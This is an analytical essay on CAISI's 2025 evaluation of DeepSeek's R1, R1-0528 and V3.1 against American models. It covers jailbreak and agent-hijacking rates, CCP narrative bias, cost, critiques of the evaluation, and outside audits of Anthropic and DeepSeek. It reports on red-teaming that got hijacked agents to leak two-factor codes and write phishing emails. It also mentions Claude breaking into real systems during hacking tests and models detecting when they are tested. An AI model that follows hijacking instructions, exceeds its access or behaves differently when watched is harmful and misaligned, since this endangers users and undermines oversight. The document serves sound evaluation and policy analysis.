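President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

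NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the main results, including the 94% in the table below. The other figures come from *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) and *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review).

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
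| Hijacked agent tried to pass on two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Hijacked agent wrote phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | 0% for the leading model |
| Misleading CCP narratives, in English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% |
| Misleading CCP narratives, in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% |

The jailbreak gap is far too large to be luck. NIST did not state in its announcement how many requests CAISI used, but even 20 per model would have been enough. If one model answered 19 of 20 requests and another answered two, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a million tests.

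The choice of jailbreak matters more than the number of requests. NIST's 94% figure comes from one "common jailbreaking technique", and FAR.AI's researchers had found that the differences between models vary a lot from attack to attack. The gap would look wider with a technique that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained their models to resist than with a new one. Such a technique would still fairly test whether DeepSeek had defended its models against publicly known attacks.

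On hijacking, CAISI reported that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on American frontier models. If 12 is the ratio of two average rates, the American average was at most about 8%, because a higher one would put R1-0528's above 100%. Ratios become unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. The ratio was about nine for login codes and has no finite value for phishing emails, because the leading American model wrote none. The absolute rates are more useful to a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its email.

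The American models' low hijacking rates don't mean that they were immune. CAISI later helped analyse a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more secure. DeepSeek's lower scores on general ability are therefore not enough to explain its hijacking results.

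NIST updated its announcement on 20 November 2025 without saying what it had changed. The updated version has the same ratios for hijacking and CCP narratives, and the same cost comparison, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), from 3 October.

### How far behind was DeepSeek?

CAISI also found that the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. It published a table of scores in December, when it evaluated Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved or questions answered correctly.

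| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Hacking | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| Science | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
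| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

An American model leads in every row, but not always the same one. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and, by half a point, on GPQA. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with open weights, on six of the eight benchmarks. Someone choosing a model to download in September 2025 would have had good reason to prefer V3.1 for most work other than hacking.

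CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results on the 13 performance benchmarks, which surprised many people because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap. CAISI measured the cost of finishing a task, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive by that measure if it writes more tokens or needs more attempts. The result also depends on the choice of GPT-5-mini, a small model that CAISI picked because it performed about as well as V3.1.

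NIST's statement that DeepSeek lagged in adoption is harder to assess. NIST noted in its announcement that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used as a baseline. But CAISI's December figures imply that people downloaded the American model gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the month after each one's release.

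### Downloaded weights against filtered services

The main question about CAISI's method is whether it tested the same kind of system from each country. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a newer Chinese model, CAISI explains that it downloaded the Chinese weights and ran them on servers it rented, without adding filters. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through those companies' services. For the safeguards and security tests, it left the companies' filters on, as they would be for an ordinary customer. CAISI warned that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

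CAISI almost certainly used a similar arrangement in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, so Ticong's statement that CAISI ran all the models from local weights can hardly be right. Whether the American filters were on is less certain. If they were, the 8% reflects, at least in part, protections that the model behind the 94% didn't have.

This matters less than it might seem for the 2025 jailbreak result. According to Ticong, the malicious requests included phishing and malware. The special filters on Opus 4 target weapons of mass destruction, so they probably wouldn't have stopped a request for a phishing email. OpenAI may have had broader filters around GPT-5.

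gpt-oss is a better check because CAISI could download it and run it in the same way as DeepSeek's models. NIST attributed the 8% to "U.S. reference models" without naming them. If gpt-oss was one of them, its own rate was at most 32%, since the four models averaged 8%. An American open-weight model would then, without help from a filter, have resisted the jailbreak far better than R1-0528 did. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of that average, the 8% comes only from closed models.

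Whether the comparison is the right one depends on how the buyer plans to use the model. CAISI's method works well for a hospital choosing between installing R1-0528 on its own servers and buying access to GPT-5, if it would use either model as delivered. If the hospital plans to put its own filters around R1-0528, the 94% figure overstates the risk.

People who use DeepSeek's chatbot need a test of DeepSeek's service, which CAISI didn't run. *Security Stress Test* partly fills this gap for the later V4 Pro, because FAR.AI's researchers sent all their attacks through DeepSeek's official API. It reports that one public jailbreak, written for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked unchanged on every request, so any filters DeepSeek had around V4 Pro in May 2026 evidently did little against it. Testing R1-0528 through DeepSeek's API might therefore not have changed CAISI's result much, though no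 such test is available to confirm this.

The comparison is nearly irrelevant for a determined attacker, who can train the refusals out of either R1-0528 or gpt-oss. CAISI acknowledged this limit in its 2026 report.

### CCP narratives

To measure political slant, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It scored the answers by how many misleading CCP talking points they agreed with, and announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many as the American ones.

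V3.1's scores fit the fourfold ratio only in Chinese, where it scored 12%, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In English it scored 5%, about twice the American figure. The fourfold ratio presumably also reflects DeepSeek's other models. In December, CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. On an expanded set of questions, the model agreed with about a quarter of the talking points in Chinese.

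These numbers are much lower than the 85% in the House committee's report, but CAISI counted agreement with particular false or misleading claims, while the committee counted censorship or misinformation in DeepSeek's answers to politically sensitive questions. A model that declines to discuss Tiananmen Square would count as censored by the committee's standard, yet it might agree with none of the claims CAISI tested.

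Independent work supports the finding that R1-0528 had a stronger slant than the first R1. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that the original model usually explored a sensitive question at length, sometimes adding China's point of view. R1-0528 more often gave a short, evasive answer that read like a statement from a Party representative. The trend had begun earlier. DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to such questions in Chinese 52% of the time, and the first R1 did so 30% of the time.

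Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the slant it measured must have come from training. Some of the slant users saw, however, may have come from DeepSeek's own service. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China differed significantly from those of mostly Western models, but answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Amazon may instead have changed its copy, which could also explain the difference. CAISI's strongest results concern R1-0528, so the two findings are compatible if the original R1's weights had only a mild slant.

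American models repeat Chinese propaganda too. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested DeepSeek's chatbot and ten others, most of them American, on ten provably false claims. As a group, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and more often in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributed the difference to the heavy influence of state-sponsored content on Mandarin-language websites. That influence could also explain some of V3.1's higher score in Chinese. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the American models had the same Chinese-language web to draw on and scored only 2% to 3% on CAISI's questions.

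### "American AI dominates"

Lutnick said the "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was far more modest than Lutnick. It wrote that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that some of its measurements had known methodological limitations. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quoted both Lutnick and the disclaimer, but took its headline from Lutnick.

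The disclaimer is partly legal boilerplate, and read literally it understates CAISI's findings, since CAISI did find American models superior on particular tasks. But Lutnick's statement goes well beyond the evidence. DeepSeek was far behind on hacking tasks, but on MMLU-Pro the gap between V3.1 and the best American model was 1.2 percentage points. CAISI also tested models from only one foreign company, so its results can't show that relying on a French model would be dangerous, or that the danger comes from a model being foreign. A company that ran its agents on an easily hijacked American model would have the same problem.

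Politicians used the evaluation at once. Representative LaHood told Axios he hoped it would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI's results somewhat support such a ban if officials would use DeepSeek's models as agents with access to government email. They don't strengthen the argument about data that officials had made since January, because CAISI didn't test the app.

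CAISI's role gives outsiders a reason to check its work. It assesses what the government calls adversary AI systems and is also the industry's main point of contact in Washington. By late 2026 it had a new name, and its duties included representing American interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. These responsibilities could affect which models CAISI tests, which comparisons it makes and which results its superiors put in a press release, but they don't make a measured rate of 94% wrong.

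### Hartford's critique

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He develops AI models, including Dolphin, which he describes as uncensored, so he has an interest in open weights and in persuading people that a model with few refusals isn't a security threat. He disclosed this at the end of his essay.

Much of Hartford's essay answers a claim that was not in NIST's announcement, that DeepSeek's weights contain spyware. He stressed that CAISI had found no back doors or spyware in the weights, and he invited readers to run a model locally and confirm that it sends nothing over the network. He was right about the weights, and this was a useful reply to people online who had read the report that way. But CAISI's warning about stolen login details concerned hijacked agents, which can leak data from a private server too.

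Hartford also accused NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's service and its weights, because NIST counted downloads while warning of risks to national security. Lutnick partly deserves this criticism, since he warned about "foreign AI" in general. It hardly applies to the jailbreak and hijacking tests, which CAISI ran on the weights and which matter most to people who download them.

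Hartford's criticism of the choice of American models was stronger. "They didn't compare to other open models," he wrote, and asked where Llama and Mistral were. CAISI had included one open model, gpt-oss, which Hartford himself had described a few paragraphs earlier as "hilariously easy to jailbreak". But a single model that OpenAI had trained carefully to refuse doesn't represent open models in general well. Other researchers had already found Meta's Llama models roughly as easy to jailbreak as R1. If CAISI had included one, the results would probably have looked less like a gap between Chinese and American models.

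As Hartford complained, CAISI also didn't test American models for American bias. Its instructions concerned foreign influence, which explains the omission. The evaluation shows that DeepSeek's models leaned towards the CCP's positions more than American models did, but not whether American models lean towards their own government's positions on other subjects.

Hartford's objection to "secret benchmarks" has some merit, because outsiders can't repeat a private test. But publishing the questions would let developers train their models on them, and CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro suggests that this concern, or at least the choice of benchmarks, matters. V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it performed like the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's set, which included private tests. Publishing the grading rules and a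 sample of the questions would have met much of Hartford's objection.

Hartford was wrong to write that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token (no methodology provided)". CAISI's claim was about the cost of completing tasks, and Daily Security Review noted that the full report explained the choice of American model and acknowledged its limits. Hartford also wanted a comparison with GPT-3 as it stood in 2020. That would have shown how much safeguards had improved, but people choosing a model in 2025 weren't considering GPT-3.

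### Did CAISI's later reports favour American models?

CAISI's later reports contain quite a lot of results in favour of Chinese models, which suggests that it did not want only to make them look bad. In December 2025 it called Kimi K2 Thinking an improvement on the best earlier open-weight models. It found the model about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

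In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI reversed its earlier finding on cost. It found only one American model of similar ability and token price, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could use for the comparison, and across the seven its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. V4 Pro also outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine capability benchmarks, including all three in mathematics.

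CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. The choice of tests still affects the estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 33 points or more on tests of abstract reasoning, hacking and moving software between programming languages, but by no more than six points on the science and mathematics tests. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, and an estimate based mainly on mathematics would have shown a much smaller lag.

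The evaluation of V4 Pro contained no results on jailbreaks, hijacking or censorship, the subjects of the harshest findings in 2025. It therefore didn't show whether those findings still applied to DeepSeek's newest model. Two months later CAISI used V4 Pro as a comparison in its tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards.

In July 2026, CAISI also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to test the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had the American companies' filters switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower the American scores, which was the right choice for measuring ability. But it also means there is no American figure to compare with their other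 finding, that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

Of the Chinese models CAISI evaluated, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, had the most favourable security results, though CAISI (2026) called its safeguards and security "mixed". From 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, CAISI chose the most effective one for each combination of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the attack (emails, calendar events and documents). None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

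CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights without filters, so a model can resist hijacking attacks through training alone. That weakens one defence of DeepSeek's 2025 results, that any model tested without its developer's filters would have done badly. But GLM-5.2 came out a year after R1-0528, and developers had learned more about hijacking by then.

GLM-5.2 did worse on requests for harmful help. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models.

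CAISI's method probably matters most for the biology result, because Anthropic's strictest filters cover biological weapons and CAISI left the American filters on for this test. The gap may reflect those filters more than any difference in how Z.ai and the American companies trained their models to refuse. CAISI could check this by repeating the biology questions with the filters off, as they were in its tests of ability.

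## Did the critics hold their own models to the same standard?

Anthropic applied the same standard to Claude and R1-0528 insofar as it asked both models the same 24 questions about biological weapons. Claude answered about half of them. But a fair comparison also requires the same configuration for both models, equally full disclosure, and the same consequence for a bad result. Anthropic met those conditions only partly, and OpenAI met fewer of them. Outsiders have since found some American models as easy to misuse as R1, and they have examined Anthropic more closely than anyone has examined DeepSeek.

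### The test and the configuration

OpenAI relied on Cisco's test when it criticised DeepSeek to the White House. The test also covered OpenAI's own models, but Lehane left out their results, including the 86% for GPT-4o. Clark gave Congress the refusal counts for both R1-0528 and Claude, so outsiders can check his comparison.

A tester can compare two models fairly by removing both providers' filters or by testing both models as a customer would use them. Anthropic probably removed the filters for its 24 questions. Clark's broader claim, however, was about finished products. In his June testimony, he said Anthropic had found that it could reduce the risk of misuse "through careful testing and controls", and that the same was not true of Chinese models. Those controls include filters and user monitoring, so a count of trained refusals tests only part of the claim.

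A later evaluation gives an idea of how much configuration can matter. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned from the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI, covers the finished V4 Pro with and without added guardrails. Under attack, the guardrails improved safety scores by 18 to 47 points out of 100, with the largest gain in biology. These figures are for a 2026 model and can't be applied to R1, but they show that a tester could move a DeepSeek model far up or down a ranking just by switching filters on or off.

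### What would Anthropic's rules have required of R1?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how much protection its models need. The versions in force in 2025 based this on a model's abilities, using a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Claude model had to meet at least ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model fell short of this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

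Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and company security that could stop most attackers, though not the best-equipped states, from stealing the model's weights. If a model needed this protection and lacked it, Anthropic had to find an interim measure that gave similar assurance or hold the model back. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3.

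R1 would not have needed ASL-3. Clark considered the original version comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, and saw no materially new risk in either version of R1. R1's better score on one set of hard weaponization questions did not change that judgement. The comparison therefore depends on whether R1 would have met ASL-2.

| What ASL-2 required | Would R1 have met it? |
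|---|---|
| A published account of the model's abilities, limits and evaluations | In part: DeepSeek published a technical paper, but apparently no biological risk evaluation |
| A usage policy that forbids catastrophic uses | Not for the weights, since the MIT licence permits almost any use |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Weakly |
| Automated detection of misuse | Not for downloaded copies |
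| Checks that customers' fine-tuning doesn't remove safeguards | Not for downloaded copies |
| Security that stops opportunistic thieves from taking the weights | No, because DeepSeek gave the weights away |

Three of these failures follow from publishing the weights, so any open model would share them. Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss would fail in the same way, however carefully they were trained. Anthropic wrote the policy for a company that keeps its weights secret.

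R1's answers about biological weapons would have mattered less under Anthropic's policy than the company's public remarks suggest. ASL-2 required Anthropic to train its models to refuse harmful requests but set no minimum refusal rate, so the "expected 50%" that Clark mentioned to Congress was not one of its rules. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although it far outscored R1-0528 on the pathogen evaluations and later refused only 28% of SecureBio's hazardous questions. The company had judged that Sonnet 4 fell below the weapons threshold, and it could monitor the model's users. Still, Sonnet 4's results had no special consequence for Claude, even though R1's low score and low refusal rate were used in an argument about DeepSeek before Congress.

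R1 would have failed more clearly on procedure. Anthropic's policy required the company to test each notably more capable model before release. Clark told the House committee in September that DeepSeek had no such framework and had not disclosed what testing it did, if any, "unlike all U.S. frontier AI labs". The criticism of DeepSeek was fair, but the comparison was generous to the American labs. When Clark made the same claim in June, Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft of its framework and had missed its own deadline for the final version.

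The American policies were also voluntary. Clark said Anthropic's August 2024 agreement with the government allowed officials to test its models, but Anthropic kept "full autonomy" over whether to release them. If Anthropic had failed to meet its own rules, it would have decided for itself what to do next.

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had had an eleven-month gap that it hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic then increased its earlier estimate of the risk from known types of weapon. Claude's protection against the same danger Anthropic had raised about R1 was therefore weaker for most of a year than Anthropic believed.

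Anthropic also changed the policy itself. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained in October 2026 that the third version had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted a long reply in which Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He listed steps that had cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards that he said had blocked potential attempts to misuse Claude for weapons. Those safeguards cost Anthropic money that DeepSeek didn't spend on R1, but a company that can rewrite its rules when they become inconvenient isn't bound by them in the way that Clark's contrast with DeepSeek implied.

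### The August 2025 exchange

Anthropic disclosed far more when it tested an American competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the early summer of 2025, and each published a long report on 27 August. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic named the models it tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), described its methods and their weaknesses, and compared the results with Claude's. Both companies said they had switched off some of the filters around their models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests.

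Anthropic found in simulated conversations that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of OpenAI's main products, were much more willing than Claude or o3 to cooperate with a malicious user. It reported that they often gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, with little or no resistance. Anthropic had described R1 in much the same words. It also found that o3, a reasoning model, behaved about as well as Claude or better overall. OpenAI found the Claude 4 models somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

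| | DeepSeek's R1 models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic first announced the finding | A remark in an interview | A full report |
| Models named | Not in the interview; R1 and R1-0528 later | All four |
| Methods described | In a few sentences | At length |
| State of the filters | Not stated | Stated |
| Reply from the developer | None invited in public | OpenAI published its own report the same day |

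Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. OpenAI had agreed to the exercise and could comment on it, and Anthropic's 24 questions were more sensitive than most of what it asked OpenAI's models. But R1's weights were public, so Anthropic didn't need permission to test it. It could have run the same simulated conversations on R1 and added a column for the results.

The exchange also makes one of Clark's statements look selective. Two weeks after Anthropic published its findings, he wrote to Congress that most American models include guardrails, whereas "Chinese models like DeepSeek often lack basic safeguards". His claim is defensible if "guardrails" includes the filters that OpenAI runs around its models. But if he meant how the models themselves behave, he left out his own company's finding that GPT-4.1 had helped a simulated terrorist.

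### American models in other people's tests

In October 2025, ten days after CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, NBC News reported on its own test of OpenAI's models. Its journalists used one publicly known jailbreak and asked for help with weapons that could cause mass casualties.

| OpenAI model | Harmful requests answered under the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss, two sizes combined | 243 of 250 (97%) |
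| o4-mini | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 |

The jailbreak never succeeded against GPT-5, but with only 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 16%. The gpt-oss result matters most here, because an American open-weight model did as badly under this jailbreak as R1-0528 had under CAISI's. The two tests used different requests and different attacks, so their results can't be used to rank the two models. They do suggest that the gap CAISI reported would have been much smaller with a different attack, at least among open-weight models.

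GPT-5-mini was also one of the American models CAISI evaluated. ChatGPT switched users to it when they exceeded their limits, so its 49% result applied to a widely used product.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, and American developers give it access to theirs before release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But the best-protected systems had come to require much more effort. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The time needed to jailbreak a model is therefore a better way to distinguish American developers from DeepSeek than whether it can be jailbroken at all. A program that tries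 many wordings against one model, as Cisco's did, doesn't measure that time.

xAI gives the clearest case of an American company that fell short of the standard the critics set for DeepSeek. On 9 July 2025 it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety evaluation. The day before, xAI's chatbot had praised Hitler in public posts. Researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic objected. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, adding that other American developers at least did something to test their models and document what they found. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

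The critics' employees used such language about an American company too. But their employers didn't send the White House or Congress a warning about Grok comparable to the ones about DeepSeek, and the government treated the two companies very differently. The Pentagon had blocked DeepSeek in January, mostly over Chinese access to data. xAI's record of weak safeguards had no obvious consequence, and within a week of Grok 4's release the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

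### One scorecard for every company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. Independent experts grade the main developers in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, using the same criteria for American and Chinese companies. The grades below are from the two 2025 editions, with scores on the American scale, where an A is worth about 4.

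| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |

In July, DeepSeek was last by a wide margin. By December it was within 0.15 points of both Meta and xAI, while xAI was 0.91 points behind Google DeepMind. The experts' grades by then put three American companies well ahead of the rest, which included two other American companies, Meta and xAI. None of the companies scored above a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable systems.

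These grades depend more on published policies and disclosures than on how models behave, so a company can earn a good mark for a thorough framework and still sell a model that answers dangerous questions. The institute cautioned in July that the index is based on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which are less common in Chinese business, and that China already regulated AI in ways the United States didn't. These differences explain some of DeepSeek's F, but not the lack of published test results, which a company can provide in any business culture.

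Seven experts graded nine companies for the index's July 2026 edition. Krishan (2026) reported in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic again came first and led in five of the six areas, though the panel criticized it for "questionable military engagements". Anthropic can therefore fairly claim to have done more than its competitors, including DeepSeek, but the index gives little support to the same claim about American companies in general.

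### Who has checked Anthropic, and who has checked DeepSeek?

The closest outside scrutiny of any of the critics has come from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them. Most of its work on Anthropic concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, rather than misuse, in which a model obeys a malicious user. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy had so far come into force mainly over human misuse, and that they were practising for duties that might follow. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and published its assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), with the report.

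METR has become harder to satisfy since then. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was very low, but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It worried in particular that Claude could tell when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. METR also said its confidence depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the danger of models automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

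Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment running through its models without its knowledge was "very unlikely". It also lists ways this could be wrong, such as models noticing tests more often than Anthropic believed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called that part of the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

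METR thought Claude's limited ability, more than proven good behaviour, was keeping the risk down. Anthropic had reasoned about R1 in much the same way when it called the model willing but not yet able. The models' faults were different, but the safety of both rested on limited ability, which developers were working hard to increase.

METR went further on research automation in a second review, in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR saw extensive private data for this work. It disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help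 other developers move faster. That reason is commercial as well as protective. But METR could tell readers that the evidence existed and outline what was missing, which no outsider has done for Anthropic's 24 questions about biological weapons.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, because a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had overlooked. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

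Some observers doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answered no, citing METR's admission that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they are weaker objections to its findings, because friendly reviewers would be more likely to err in Anthropic's favour, and METR's reviews were often unflattering. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, made the more general complaint that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

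DeepSeek has had no comparable examination of its internal practices. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents inside developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but DeepSeek did not. Outside groups tested DeepSeek's finished models late in 2026. In October the Beijing group Fangcun AI published 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) called an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Concordia AI's report on V4 Pro followed in November.

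Concordia AI had more freedom to publish than METR did in October. DeepSeek paid for its evaluation but could not revise or block it, whereas Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it redacted nothing. But Concordia AI had much less access. It could send requests to V4 Pro and read the answers, but could not see DeepSeek's internal records. Such tests can't reveal an unnoticed gap in a company's filters or a break-in during its private testing, so the longer public list of failures at Anthropic is no evidence that DeepSeek has had fewer.

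## How did DeepSeek respond, and did its later models become safer?

DeepSeek apparently made no public reply to Cisco, Anthropic or OpenAI in early 2025. Its fullest response came on 17 September, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 with a safety evaluation. DeepSeek's own results supported the main complaint about jailbreaks: without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of the jailbreak requests. By 2026 its newest model, V4 Pro, refused plainly worded harmful requests in an outside test, but jailbreaks still worked on it almost every time.

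### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

In the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that R1's reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that further training could undo a public model's protections. They rated R1's safety as "moderate" on its own, comparable to GPT-4o's, and "superior" with DeepSeek's filter running.

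The full results are in a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used six public benchmarks covering subjects such as self-harm, fraud, social bias and needless refusals. They also wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. For the jailbreak test, they combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

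| Model | Average safety score on six benchmarks | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 95.0 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| R1 without the filter | 85.9 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6 | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 93.6 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
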